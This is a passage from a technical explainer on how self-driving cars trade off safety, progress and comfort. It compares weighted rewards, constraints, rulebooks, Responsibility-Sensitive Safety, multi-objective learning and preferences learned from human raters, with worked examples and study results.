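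The results for pedestrians were similar. A collision penalty discourages a car from hitting pedestrians but doesn't encourage it to let them cross. When a pedestrian was waiting at a crossing, the car stopped in 39% of 64 scenarios. When the pedestrian was already walking across, the car stopped before the crossing in 14% of cases, passed behind the pedestrian in 71%, and drove across in front of them in the remaining 15%.

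The car also learned other lawful behaviour that had no term in the reward. It started in the wrong lane for a turn in 128 scenarios, and it changed lanes before turning in all but one. Turning from the correct lane helps a car reach its next waypoint without a collision, so omitting it from the reward did little harm. This is a practical example of the exception to the omission theorem, since the car kept the omitted attribute because it helped earn reward.

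Drivers with a very low penalty weight for leaving the road did so more often, but raising the weight above a quarter of its maximum made no further difference. If weights are spread evenly, about 19% of pairs of drivers include at least one with a collision weight below 0.1, but such pairs accounted for 49% of collisions. The other driver's weight made little difference, so a well-chosen objective for one car can't prevent all the crashes caused by another car with a low collision weight.

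### How much does length explain?

Gigaflow and the Tartu system have similar rewards but very different results, so something other than the number of reward terms must account for most of the gap. Possible causes include the maps, network size and amount of training. Gigaflow trained on variants of CARLA's own towns, while the Tartu policies had not trained on those towns. Gigaflow's network is also about ten times larger, and it trained on 9,500 years of simulated driving, compared with 630 and 57 years for the two Tartu policies. Sisask and colleagues found in early experiments that model size made little difference, but they didn't test the other possible causes separately.

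The comparison between Roach and CaRL is better controlled, because one team trained both rewards with the same algorithm and simulator. It is good evidence that the Roach reward fails with large batches under those conditions. But besides differing in length, Roach adds its terms whereas CaRL multiplies them, and only Roach compares the car with handwritten rules. Any of these differences could explain the failure. To isolate the effect of length, researchers would have to add or remove one term at a time and retune the training settings for each version.

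The number of terms in an objective is uncertain. CaRL has one source of points but a list of penalties, and Cusumano-Towner and colleagues describe ten terms as minimal. The studies' scores aren't directly comparable either. Gigaflow scored 92 on the CARLA benchmark Longest6, while CaRL scored 64 on a revised version in which other traffic moves two to three times as fast.

What each reward term measures seems to matter more than the number of terms. Roach learned to wait at green lights because its reward function rewarded it for matching a speed, which is a way of driving rather than a result. The Tartu car ignored stop signs and drove around stop lines because its reward left out an outcome or measured it badly. Removing terms from the reward might help with the first kind of fault but would make the second worse.

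Sisask and colleagues propose to lengthen their objective with penalties for running red lights at junctions and for passing pedestrians who are waiting to cross. They can't yet write a term for giving way, because they have not found a general rule that a program could use to decide whether a car has given way at a line. For behaviour like this, they suggest adding human driving data to self-play, as Cornelisse and colleagues did.

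## Do priorities, constraints or separate scores do better?

Every objective in the last section gave the car a single reward at each step, so the weight of collisions relative to progress was fixed before each drive began, even for Gigaflow's adjustable drivers. A designer can instead set a limit on collisions, rank the criteria by priority, or train many policies and let someone choose between them afterwards.

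### A limit instead of a weight

*Constrained optimisation* maximises one criterion subject to limits on the others. A designer might want the shortest average journey with at most one collision per million trips. Regulators and passengers can discuss such a limit more easily than a penalty measured in points. However, most learning algorithms still need a single reward.

A *Lagrange multiplier*, written λ, supplies one. Let T(π) be the average journey time of policy π in minutes, R(π) its collisions per million trips, and d the limit. The algorithm looks for the policy that minimises

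$$L(\pi, \lambda) = T(\pi) + \lambda\,(R(\pi) - d)$$

For any given λ, this is an ordinary weighted sum with λ as the weight on collisions. The designer doesn't choose λ, however. The algorithm improves the policy for the current λ, compares the collision rate with the limit, and then adjusts the weight:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\bigl(0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(R(\pi) - d)\bigr)$$

Here η sets the size of the adjustment. Too many collisions raise λ, which makes the next policy more careful. If the car stays well within the limit, λ falls, possibly to zero.

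Suppose a brisk policy takes 8 minutes with 1.1 collisions per million trips, a careful one takes 10 minutes with 0.9, and the limit is 1. Training starts with the weight λ at 0 and the step size η at 20, and lower scores are better. The brisk policy scores better at first but exceeds the limit by 0.1, so λ rises by 2 in each round. When λ reaches 10, both policies score 9, because 8 + 10 × 0.1 = 10 − 10 × 0.1. Above 10 the careful policy scores better and λ falls, so λ stays near 10 while the car switches between the two policies. Using each policy for half the trips meets the limit exactly and averages 9 minutes. A designer who wants one fixed policy has to choose the careful one, which takes a minute longer than the mixture.

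A limit can also select a compromise that no set of weights would. In the earlier example, policy A scored 10 for safety and 0 for speed, B scored 0 and 10, and C scored 4 and 4. If the designer requires a safety score of at least 4, C is the fastest single policy that qualifies. But the multiplier turns the problem back into a weighted sum, and C never has the highest weighted sum. The result is a mixture of 40% A and 60% B, which averages 4 for safety and 6 for speed, but every trip scores 0 on one of the two. To get C, the optimiser has to reject each policy that breaks the limit instead of penalising the violation.

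Skalse and Abate proved that no reward given at each step can reproduce the ranking of policies set by the rule "maximise one criterion once another has reached a required minimum". Their proof concerns the ranking of all policies, including bad ones, so it doesn't rule out the multiplier method, which only has to lead to a good policy.

Accidents are rare, so a batch of trips can contain no collisions and lower λ even if the policy is too dangerous. Their rarity also causes problems with a large penalty.

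### Ranking the rules

*Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes a method that the self-driving company nuTonomy used in its cars. A *rule* scores a complete trajectory, including the movements of everyone nearby, by how badly it breaks the rule. Zero means full compliance. A speed-limit rule could count the seconds above the limit, and a rule against hurting people could measure the kinetic energy that a collision transfers to human bodies.

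A *rulebook* is a set of such rules with a ranking, which may leave some pairs of rules unranked. Trajectory x is at least as good as trajectory y if, for every rule that x breaks more badly than y, there is a higher-ranked rule that x breaks less badly.

Suppose a cyclist falls in front of a car that can't stop in time. A solid line separates the car from the oncoming lane, which is empty. (Censi and colleagues use an unspecified obstacle instead of a cyclist.)

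| Trajectory | Energy transferred to the cyclist | Time across the solid line |
|---|---|---|
| Brake in lane | 1,000 joules | 0 seconds |
| Swerve and return | 0 | 2 seconds |
| Swerve and stay across | 0 | 6 seconds |

The rule against hurting people ranks above the rule against crossing the line, so nobody has to decide how many seconds across the line are as bad as one joule. Both swerves beat braking because they violate the higher rule less, even though they violate the line rule more. The two swerves tie on the higher rule, so the line rule decides between them and favours the shorter one. The line rule measures the degree of violation, so it still applies after the car has crossed, and the car returns to its lane as soon as it can.

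The designer can leave two priorities unranked where either choice is acceptable. In another example, a parked vehicle partly blocks the lane. The car can stop behind it, squeeze past within the lane, or cross the lane boundary and leave more room. Getting past the blockage is the highest priority and a short path is the lowest. Lane keeping and clearance come in between, unranked against each other. Both ways of passing therefore rank above stopping, but neither ranks above the other. When the researchers put lane keeping above clearance, nuTonomy's planner squeezed past, and when they reversed the order, it crossed the boundary.

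Censi and colleagues prove that a designer can rank two previously unranked rules, add a new rule below all the others, or merge rules of equal rank into one without changing any existing strict preference between trajectories. The merged rule can be a weighted sum with positive weights, so weights can reappear within a level. In a test of a lane change near a junction, the researchers used the sum of a penalty for changing lanes late and a constant times a penalty for turning, and changing the constant changed the car's path.

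nuTonomy's rulebooks had about 15 rules for a limited area of operation. Censi and colleagues estimated that full coverage of the rules in Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, in roughly a dozen priority groups, down to cases such as not frightening farm animals. They considered only the top place of human safety to be settled.

A ranking that looks reasonable can have harsh consequences. In one experiment, a car travelling at 9.5 metres per second suddenly detected two vehicles about 12 metres ahead, one in each lane, both moving slowly towards it. At its maximum braking of 3.5 m/s², the car needed about 13 metres to stop. When the rulebook treated all collisions alike, the car swerved and hit the vehicle in the opposite lane, because the longer path gave it more room to slow down. When avoiding collisions that were the car's own fault took priority over avoiding those caused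 by others, it stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle that was driving the wrong way. This impact was faster, and the ranking would have led to the same choice however large the difference in severity.

### Safety rules outside the objective

The idea of separating collisions by fault comes from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a model from Mobileye, which develops driver-assistance and self-driving systems. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) points out that no car can guarantee to avoid every accident. A car surrounded by traffic on a motorway can't stop the others from hitting it, and a ban on such situations would keep it parked. RSS is therefore meant to ensure that the car never causes an accident and can compensate for other drivers' reasonable mistakes.

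The model turns five common-sense rules into mathematics: don't hit anyone from behind, don't cut in recklessly, don't insist on right of way, take care where visibility is poor, and avoid any accident you can avoid without causing another. For the first rule, the car needs a safe distance from the vehicle in front. Let $v_r$ be the speed of the rear car and $v_f$ the speed of the front car. The worst case is that the front car brakes at its hardest, $b_{max}$, while the rear car accelerates at a for a response time ρ and then brakes at only $b_{min}$. The safe distance is

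$$d = v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + a\rho)^2}{2b_{min}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_{max}}$$

or zero if the formula gives a negative number. The first three terms are the distance the rear car covers before it stops, and the last is the distance the front car covers.

If the distance becomes unsafe, the rear car must react within the response time and then brake at $b_{min}$ or harder until it has stopped or the distance is safe again. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car that follows this rule will never hit the one in front, provided the front car doesn't reverse or brake harder than $b_{max}$.

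Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) works outside the objective by restricting the planner's choice of actions. It sets a maximum acceleration for each nearby vehicle, and the car must obey the lowest of these limits. The planner can optimise speed and comfort within that limit, but it cannot leave less than the safe distance, however much time that would save.

The proof also reduces the dependence on test mileage. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues suggest that society might accept one fatality per billion hours of automated driving. To support a claim of meeting that rate with test drives alone, a company would need about 30 billion miles, and it would have to start again after every change to the planning software. A proof about the rules holds for any planner that obeys them. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) uses KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine software decisions with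 continuous motion, to check the rules for driving in a single lane. It confirms that no collisions occur in the model and derives program code to which the proof also applies.

The proof says nothing about how real drivers brake. Suppose both cars travel at 20 metres per second, the response time is half a second, and the rear car may accelerate at 2 m/s² before braking at 4 m/s². The safe distance then depends on the hardest braking that the designer expects from the car in front:

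| Hardest braking by the front car | Safe distance |
|---|---|
| 6 m/s² | 32 metres |
| 8 m/s² | 40 metres |
| 10 m/s² | 45 metres |
| No limit | 65 metres |

If the model assumes too low a maximum braking rate for the vehicle ahead, the car is exposed when that vehicle brakes harder than expected. If it assumes no maximum, the car has to treat every vehicle in front as if it were standing still, which would disrupt normal traffic. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off and argue that regulators should set the figures. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) makes a similar point about the whole model, that the line it draws between assertive and aggressive driving depends on what a particular society accepts.

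### One truck, many policies

Multi-objective learning keeps a separate score for each criterion and produces a range of policies. *Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Tactical Decision Making in Heavy-Duty Vehicles* (Pathare, Laine and Chehreghani, 2026) applies it to a simulated 44-tonne electric truck on three kilometres of a three-lane motorway. About once a second, the truck chooses a speed, a following distance or a lane change.

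Each step returns three scores in euros. The safety score is +4.41 on arrival, the revenue from the trip, and −1,000 for a collision. The other two are the costs of the driver, at 50 euros an hour, and electricity, at 0.50 euros per kilowatt-hour. A single neural network receives the truck's situation and a set of weights for the three scores. During training, the algorithm repeatedly selects the weights with the largest predicted improvement over its existing policies and trains with those. Afterwards, an operator can enter new weights without retraining the network.

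Pathare and colleagues evaluated 500 sets of weights in five runs each, discarded every policy that had a collision, and kept those that no other policy dominated. On an empty road, 19 remained. Four of them show the range:

| Average speed (m/s) | Arrived | Energy (euros) | Driver (euros) | Total cost (euros) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | Never | 0.16 | 2.79 | 2.95 |
| 19.0 | Always | 1.63 | 2.20 | 3.83 |
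| 21.2 | Always | 1.76 | 1.98 | 3.74 |
| 23.0 | Always | 2.35 | 1.80 | 4.15 |

An operator who pays more for drivers than for electricity can choose a faster policy and see its cost in the table. The cheapest successful policies came close to the 3.68 euros that the researchers calculated for an ideal constant speed.

The truck in the first row barely moves, much like the parked car. It uses the least energy, so no other policy dominates it. It also has the lowest total cost, because the simulation ends after 200 decisions and the driver's pay stops at about 2.80 euros. In medium traffic, 11 of the 22 remaining policies failed to arrive in at least one of their five runs, as did 12 of 17 in heavy traffic. The Pareto front doesn't exclude these policies, so someone still has to check the arrival rate and reject them.

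The separate scores also contain prices the designers set in advance. The 1,000 euros for a collision represents the part of an insurance claim that the truck's owner pays, not the harm to other people. It equals 20 hours of the driver's pay. With equal weights, a successful trip makes a profit of about 0.67 euros, so about 1,500 successful trips, or 4,500 kilometres, offset one collision. An operator can raise the weight on safety, but that also raises the value of arriving, because the safety score includes both collisions and arrivals.

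The truck supplements this score with a fixed filter that blocks lane changes when the gaps to other vehicles are too small. Training without the filter produced fewer collision-free policies. Five clean runs are weak evidence of safety, since a policy that crashes on one trip in ten would complete all five without a crash 59% of the time.

More criteria make the method much harder to use. With weights in steps of 0.1, three criteria allow 66 combinations, while the eight attributes that Knox and colleagues list would allow 19,448. Park and Sung (2025), in *Reward Dimension Reduction for Scalable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, note that most benchmarks have only two to four objectives. They propose compressing a longer list into a few combined scores, which they tested on a task with sixteen objectives. They also observe that researchers have paid far less attention to finding out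 which policy a user wants than to training the policies. Like many such methods, the truck's network uses weighted sums, so it isn't designed to find compromises that no set of weights would select.

### Five levels at an intersection

*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues, March 2026) directly compares a weighted sum with a ranking of the same driving criteria. In the CARLA simulator, a car had to approach and cross intersections without traffic lights, where drivers have to work out among themselves who goes first. Using input from a camera and a laser scanner, the car chose a target speed and a position in the lane, and a separate planner turned these into a path.

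The objective had five levels:

1. Safety: no collisions and no leaving the road.
2. Risk: keep clear of other vehicles and avoid situations likely to end in a collision.
3. Lane keeping.
4. Progress along the route at a suitable speed.
5. Comfort.

A strict ranking of these levels can stop the car altogether. Suppose that waiting leaves a clearance of 2.00 metres and driving on leaves 1.98. Risk ranks above progress, so the car waits because of a two-centimetre difference, and the same thing can happen at the next decision. The car's forecasts of future reward are also noisy, so the difference may not be real. Pass-or-fail rules avoid this because both clearances may count as sufficient, so progress can decide, but a learned forecast almost never gives two actions exactly the same value.

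Abouelazm and colleagues fix this by adding a tolerance. For each level, the network predicts the range of returns each action could produce, from bad luck to good. The algorithm rescales these predictions and builds an ideal from the best return any action achieves at each degree of luck. It then measures how far each action falls short of this ideal on average. If two actions differ by no more than the tolerance, they tie on that level, and the algorithm compares them on the next one.

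For example, suppose that waiting falls short of the ideal for safety by 0.05 and pulling out by 0.35, a difference of 0.30. With a tolerance of 0.4, the two actions tie on safety, and pulling out may win because it makes more progress. With a tolerance of 0.2, the algorithm eliminates pulling out at the first level, however much more progress it would make.

The car used the ranking to choose actions. In most versions, the researchers also used it in training, so the forecast for progress was based on the car later choosing only among actions not ruled out at the higher levels.

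They compared these versions with three systems that had no ranking. The first learned from a weighted sum of the five rewards. The second, an ensemble, used the same sum but had five output branches to match the size of the ranked network. The third learned a separate value for each criterion and averaged them to choose an action. The researchers trained every system with three random seeds and evaluated each trained policy three times, on one T-junction and two four-way intersections not used in training. Density is the number of active road users as a share of the maximum.

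| System | Success, density 0.5 | Success, density 0.75 | Success, density 1.0 | Collisions, density 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 74% | 51% | 43% | 54% |
| Weighted sum, ensemble | 70% | 53% | 50% | 49% |
| Separate values, averaged | 59% | 37% | 39% | 60% |
| Ranking in training, tolerance 0.4 | 76% | 58% | 46% | 51% |
| Ranking for choosing only, tolerance 0.2 | 82% | 65% | 61% | 34% |
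| Ranking in training, tolerance 0.2 | 82% | 68% | 64% | 35% |

In the densest traffic, the ranking with the tighter tolerance raised success from 43% to 64%. Its results also varied less, with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points compared with 18 for the weighted sum. Separate values did not help by themselves, because averaging them let a gain in comfort make up for a loss of safety.

The size of the tolerance mattered at least as much as the ranking. With a tolerance of 0.4, the ranked system did slightly worse in the densest traffic than the ensemble trained on a weighted sum. Success also depended on how the system compared actions, falling to 22% when the researchers switched to a standard measure based only on the worst outcomes. The exact order seems to have been less important, since a version that left risk and lane keeping unranked also reached 64%.

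At the tighter tolerance, using the ranking in training raised or maintained success at every density, but collisions also rose slightly, from 14% to 18% in the lightest traffic and from 34% to 35% in the densest. This is probably because fewer cars ran out of time. In the densest traffic, about 4% of runs ended without success, a collision or leaving the road when the ranking was used only for choosing, compared with less than 1% when training used it too. The differences are small for three seeds, but they don't suggest that using the ranking more strictly made the car more cautious.

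The comparison also covers only one set of weights, taken from the group's earlier work, and a better set might have narrowed the gap. A car that collides in 35% of runs is far from usable, even though its objective ranks collisions first. The car can only choose among the available actions, using its own forecasts of their results. Ranking safety first doesn't prevent a crash if the car misjudges the speed of an approaching vehicle or has already driven into a position where every action is dangerous.

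### Do the trade-offs come back?

A defender of weighted sums can object that all these methods still trade safety for speed, and only hide the exchange rate. This is largely true of limits. In the first example, the limit implied a price for collisions that the designer never stated. λ settled at 10, so one more collision per million trips was worth 10 minutes on every trip, or 10 million minutes per collision. At 20 dollars an hour, that is about 3.3 million dollars. If every collision killed someone, the implied value of preventing one death would be less than a quarter of the American government's figure of 14.2 million dollars. If one collision in ten did, it would be more than twice that figure.

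The other methods also depend on numbers that somebody has to choose. In RSS, the assumed braking of the car in front determines how much road space the car behind gives up for safety. A rulebook needs a threshold for sufficient clearance, and the truck's operator eventually has to choose weights. The tolerance in the CARLA study is perhaps the hardest to justify. It measures a difference between rescaled forecasts, so it has no unit that a regulator or passenger could interpret, yet halving it changed the success rate by 18 percentage points.

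Unlike a weight, a tolerance lets even the smallest gain in progress justify any loss of safety within the limit, but lets no gain justify a larger loss. This can produce inconsistent choices. Suppose three actions fall short of the ideal for safety by 0, 0.15 and 0.30, and the less safe ones make more progress. With a tolerance of 0.2, the first and second tie on safety, as do the second and third, so the one that makes more progress wins in each pair. But the first beats the third on safety, so the preferences are circular. The algorithm resolves this by eliminating the third action at the safety level and then picking the second. If the first action were unavailable, however, it would pick the third, so an option that the car doesn't take can change what it does. Small losses can also add up, because a car can give up a little safety at every decision without ever exceeding the tolerance.

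So the objection shows that people still have to make the trade-off, but not that every method is equivalent to a weighted sum. An outright limit can select policy C, and RSS never allows a car to drive too close, however much time that would save.

The methods also make the judgements easier to find. Knox and colleagues had to calculate returns to find out which outcomes scored higher under published rewards, whereas anyone can read a five-level ranking and disagree with it. Censi and colleagues argue that national or global regulation should set the priorities on safety and liability after an informed public debate, and that manufacturers should be free to settle the lower-level details. Their three operations allow this because a manufacturer can add detail without reversing a preference that the regulator has set.

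People can also change such an objective more easily. The truck's operator can respond to a rise in electricity prices on the same day, and a regulator can require a longer following distance on icy roads by changing one braking figure in RSS. In the CARLA study, the ranking worked almost as well when the car used it only to choose actions. Engineers might therefore be able to reorder the levels without retraining, although Abouelazm and colleagues did not test this.

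An auditor who reads the ranking learns what the designers wanted, but not how well the car achieves it. The proof for RSS goes further, because it shows that following the rules prevents a type of crash, as long as other drivers behave as the model assumes. For a learned system like the one at the intersections, the auditor would still have to count the crashes.

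## Can the trade-offs be learned from people?

Engineers can try to infer weights, limits and tolerances from people instead of choosing these numbers themselves. They can watch how people drive or ask them which of two drives is better.

### Working backwards from good driving

*Inverse reinforcement learning* looks for a reward that would explain examples of driving. *The Reasonable Crowd* (Helou, Dusi and colleagues, 2021) says that several such methods assume the reward is a weighted sum of attributes chosen by the engineer and estimate the weights from the data.

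Suppose a driver takes ten minutes to reach the station without braking hard, although she could have arrived in eight minutes with three hard brakes. If each minute carries a penalty of one point, a hard brake must carry a penalty of at least two thirds of a point. On another day she accepts one hard brake to save two minutes, so the penalty for a hard brake is at most two points. Any penalty between these limits explains both choices, but the exact value affects what she should do in new situations. For example, she should accept a hard brake to save one minute if the penalty is below one point, but not if it is above.

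This calculation assumes that the driver always picks the best option. A reward of zero for everything is then also consistent with her behaviour, because it makes every drive equally good. For this reason, and because real drivers are inconsistent, many methods assume only that she is more likely to choose better drives. A common model makes the probability of a drive proportional to $e^{G}$, where G is its return. With a reward of zero, this model predicts that she chooses at random, which fits a real driver badly.

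The method still requires the engineer to list everything that influenced the driver. If the driver slows down near a school because children might run out, and no attribute represents schools or children, the algorithm may infer that she prefers to drive slowly.

Learning the trade-offs from people also relies on their errors being random. *Interpretable Modelling of Driving Behaviors in Interactive Driving Scenarios* (2019) argues that drivers depart systematically from expected utility, particularly when they interact with one another. A model that ignores this can mispredict what drivers will do, which might cause a collision. Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink add that developers rarely validate the driver models that controllers use to predict how people will respond to an automated car.

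Demonstrations are also scarce where the trade-offs matter most. Few recordings show a driver choosing between two collisions, and staging such a choice on a real road would be unethical. In *Human behavior modeling in naturalistic driving*, Cornelisse reports from a research workshop that models of ordinary driving are becoming quite good, but rare, high-stakes situations remain difficult.

### Asking which drive is better

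Comparisons avoid this shortage, because engineers can simulate any situation and show people two ways of driving through it. To turn the answers into scores, they usually assume that the probability of preferring drive A to drive B depends on the difference between their returns:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(G(A) - G(B))}}$$

This *logistic* formula follows from the model of demonstrations above when only two drives are available. If the scores are equal, people choose each drive half the time. If the scores differ by 1, people choose the higher-scoring drive 73% of the time, and if they differ by 3, 95% of the time. The algorithm adjusts the scores, or the weights used to compute them, until the formula makes the observed choices as likely as possible.

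Helou and colleagues used this approach at Motional. They paid 65 people to watch pairs of simulated drives through the same traffic and pick the more reasonable one, collecting 40,560 answers on 1,682 pairs from 92 traffic scenarios. They then used a version of the Bradley–Terry model to score each drive from these answers, and treated the higher-scoring drive in each pair as the correct answer.

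The researchers then trained models to predict these answers from how badly each drive broke 14 rules, including rules on collisions, clearance and speed. Their logistic regression uses the formula above, with a weighted sum of rule violations as the score. It needs no other information about the traffic, and an engineer can read its weights.

The formula assumes that all raters share one underlying score and differ only by random error. It also assumes that people choose less consistently when two drives are closer in value, so a learned score measures how consistently people choose, which can differ from how much the choice matters. Four pairs from the study illustrate this. The last column shows the score gap that would fit the votes on that pair alone.

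| Preferred drive | Votes | Implied gap |
|---|---|---|
| Hits a vehicle instead of a pedestrian | 29 of 34 | 1.8 |
| Has more room on one side and less on the other | 11 of 14 | 1.3 |
| Passes a pedestrian in the road at a much lower speed | 33 of 34 | 3.5 |
| Doesn't change lanes to keep away from a pedestrian beside the road | 14 of 14 | Infinite |

On these votes, an unnecessary lane change is a clearer fault than hitting a pedestrian instead of a vehicle. This may be partly because the videos didn't always show clearly whether a collision had occurred. But even with perfect videos, near-unanimous agreement about a small fault would produce a larger gap than a contested choice between two severe outcomes. Practical methods limit the weights, which removes the infinite value but doesn't fix this problem.

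Helou and colleagues note that people find it difficult to judge comfort and speed when they watch a simulation rather than ride in the car. Their raters had each driven more than 20,000 miles in North America, so their answers represent experienced drivers better than pedestrians or cyclists who have never driven.

### Checking a reward when the true one is unknown

Researchers can simulate a person whose reward is known and measure how closely an algorithm recovers it. Real people's rewards are unknown, so researchers can only check how well the learned reward predicts further answers. A reward that predicts those answers well may still be wrong in situations where an error would do the most harm.

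The models in *The Reasonable Crowd* had this problem. On scenarios held back from training, logistic regression predicted the correct answer for 79.1% of pairs, and a random forest, which combines many decision trees, did so for 82.3%. Yet in the pair with the two collisions, both models rated hitting the pedestrian as better. Collisions were not rare in the data, appearing in about 14% of all pairs. But a wrong answer on any one pair lowers accuracy by only 0.06 percentage points, whether the pair involves a collision or lane position.

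Experts at Motional had also ranked the 14 rules by hand without seeing the data. Their rulebook left 118 pairs unranked. With a small decision tree to settle those, it predicted 78.4% of the answers, and it always put the pedestrian first. The learned models were therefore little or no more accurate than the experts' ranking, and they lost its guarantee about collisions. However, the answers revealed faults in the rules. The rulebook required more clearance from pedestrians beside the road than people thought necessary, and it had no rule about giving way at a crossing.

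The answers also contain little information about acceptable risk. Each video shows one outcome, whereas a policy produces a range of outcomes with different probabilities. To compare policies, a utility function has to reflect which odds people would accept, but a gap of 1.8 between two videos' scores reflects only how consistently people chose one over the other. An optimiser that maximises the expected value of these scores would trade off risks according to that consistency.

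Engineers can still test a learned reward with the checks that Knox and colleagues designed for handwritten ones, such as comparing the scores it gives to a crash and to a parked car. This doesn't require knowing the true reward, but engineers have to think of the right drives to compare, and an optimiser may find a high-scoring drive unlike anything the raters saw.

### How far do people agree about good driving?

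The figures from Helou and colleagues show how quickly agreement falls when a drive involves compromises. They don't measure how often people disagree about ordinary traffic, because the researchers deliberately included both easy and difficult comparisons.

| Share of votes for the more popular drive | Pairs | Share of all pairs | Random forest's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–60% | 180 | 11% | 61% |
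| 60–70% | 146 | 9% | 65% |
| 70–80% | 325 | 19% | 76% |
| 80–90% | 268 | 16% | 83% |
| 90–100% | 763 | 45% | 93% |

More than nine in ten raters agreed on 45% of the pairs, while 11% of the pairs split 60 to 40 or closer. The median rater matched the correct answer 84.1% of the time, so a model that reached 100% would agree with the crowd's average much more closely than a typical rater does. When a model gets a divided pair wrong, it is hard to tell whether it has misunderstood the drive or the "correct" answer is close to arbitrary.

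Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, asks trained raters for scores instead of comparisons. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark of 4,021 recorded situations that are rare in normal driving, such as a falling scooter or a flock of birds on the road. For each situation, a rater picks three possible five-second trajectories, at least one of them good, and scores each from 0 to 10.

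Every trajectory starts with 10 points. The rater deducts 2 for each fault in safety, legality or reaction time, and 1 each for unnecessary braking and inefficiency. The score is therefore a weighted sum, with weights that Waymo chose. A trajectory whose only fault concerns safety scores 8, as does one that brakes unnecessarily and makes slow progress. A trajectory with all five faults would score 2, but raters may deduct more when several faults occur together. The raters identify the faults, but Waymo has mostly decided how much each one matters.

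The benchmark then scores a planner by how close its own trajectory comes to the rated ones. Let s be a rated trajectory's score, and let $\Delta_{\text{lng}}$ and $\Delta_{\text{lat}}$ be the planner's distance from it along and across the direction of travel. With allowances $\tau_{\text{lng}}$ and $\tau_{\text{lat}}$, the planner receives

$$s \times 0.1^{\max\left\{\max\left(\frac{\Delta_{\text{lng}}}{\tau_{\text{lng}}},\ \frac{\Delta_{\text{lat}}}{\tau_{\text{lat}}}\right) - 1,\ 0\right\}}$$

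A planner that stays within the allowances gets the full score. At higher speeds, the sideways allowance after five seconds is 1.8 metres, and a planner 2.7 metres to the side of a trajectory rated 10 gets 3.2 at that point. The benchmark takes the best result among the three rated trajectories, averages the results at three and five seconds, and raises any average below 4 to 4.

The minimum score of 4 hides differences between bad drives. A planner gets 4 whether it closely follows a trajectory rated 1 or turns right when every rated trajectory turns left. When raters score two trajectories below 4, the planner's score doesn't reflect how much worse they judged one to be than the other.

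Even so, the ratings contain information that a recording of one driver doesn't. Xu and colleagues found only a mild relationship between a planner's score and its average distance from the recorded car's path. One planner stayed unusually close to the recordings but scored poorly with the raters. Another planner, Poutine, used the raters' score as its reward and reached 7.99. AutoVLA, a similar system whose reward was closeness to the recordings, reached 7.56. The two systems also used different training data, so the reward may not explain the whole gap.

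Xu and colleagues publish a single score for each trajectory and no figure for agreement between raters. A reader can't tell whether an 8 reflects a fault that several people would have found or one that a single person noticed and others would have ignored.

### One number for a divided crowd

Suppose 60% of answers favour a brisk drive and 40% favour a calm one. The logistic formula gives the brisk drive a reward 0.4 points higher. This could mean that everyone is nearly indifferent and chooses the brisk drive slightly more often, or that 60% of people always want the brisk drive and 40% always want the calm one. Both cases produce the same data and the same learned reward.

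An optimiser that follows this reward chooses the brisk drive every time. That hardly matters if everyone is nearly indifferent, but if opinions are fixed, four passengers in ten get the style they like less on every trip. Unlike the average score, separate scores for each person or a record of who gave which answer would distinguish the two cases.

A majority can also be inconsistent when each member is consistent. Suppose three people rank three routes:

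| Person | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Motorway | Coast road | Town centre |
| Second | Coast road | Town centre | Motorway |
| Third | Town centre | Motorway | Coast road |

Two of the three prefer the motorway to the coast road, two prefer the coast road to the town centre, and two prefer the town centre to the motorway. No set of scores can match all three majorities. By symmetry, the Bradley–Terry model gives the routes equal scores, as it would if nobody had a preference between them.

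In these cases, the learned number summarises votes and needn't represent any one person's preferences. It may still be a reasonable way to settle a dispute, as an election is, depending on who votes and what the losing side has to accept. Collecting more answers from the same raters won't show whether it is reasonable.

### Thirty minutes of human driving

Engineers can also use human driving without first turning it into a reward. In a June 2026 study, Cornelisse and colleagues kept a simple reward of +1 for reaching the goal and −1 for a collision or leaving the road, and added a penalty for departing from a model of human driving.

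They first trained this model, called the *anchor*, to predict what a human driver would do in each situation. Its data came from 200 scenes of nine seconds each, or 30 minutes in total, in which an expert was driving a Waymo car by hand. They then fixed the anchor and trained a new policy by self-play. If τ is the anchor, π the policy and o what the car observes, training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{PPO}} + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{o}\left[\sum_a \tau(a \mid o)\,\log\frac{\tau(a \mid o)}{\pi(a \mid o)}\right]$$

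The first term, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{PPO}}$, is the usual loss for learning from the reward. The sum is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, which measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. Suppose people brake in a certain situation 90% of the time and otherwise accelerate. The divergence is 0 for a policy that also brakes 90% of the time, about 0.4 for one that brakes half the time, and about 1.8 for one that brakes 10% of the time. Training adds up the divergence over the situations the policy reaches and multiplies the total by λ, which Cornelisse and colleagues set at 0.075.

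The weight λ is another exchange rate, between the reward and resemblance to people. But unlike a reward for what the car does, the penalty depends on the probabilities of all the available actions, including those the car doesn't take, so two policies could produce the same drive and receive different penalties.

Cornelisse and colleagues tested the policies in 10,000 new scenes where the other road users replayed recorded movements. They also tested SMART, a system that learns only by imitation.

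| Training | Human data | All collisions | At-fault collisions | Left the road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | None | 2.7% | 2.1% | 0.6% |
| Self-play with anchor | 10 minutes | 3.9% | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| Self-play with anchor | 30 minutes | 2.0% | 0.7% | 1.4% |
| Self-play with anchor | 3 hours | 1.6% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| Self-play with anchor | 30 hours | 1.4% | 0.8% | 1.1% |
| Imitation | 30 minutes | 17.9% | 12.5% | 16.8% |
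| Imitation | 52 days | 4.4% | 1.6% | 1.1% |

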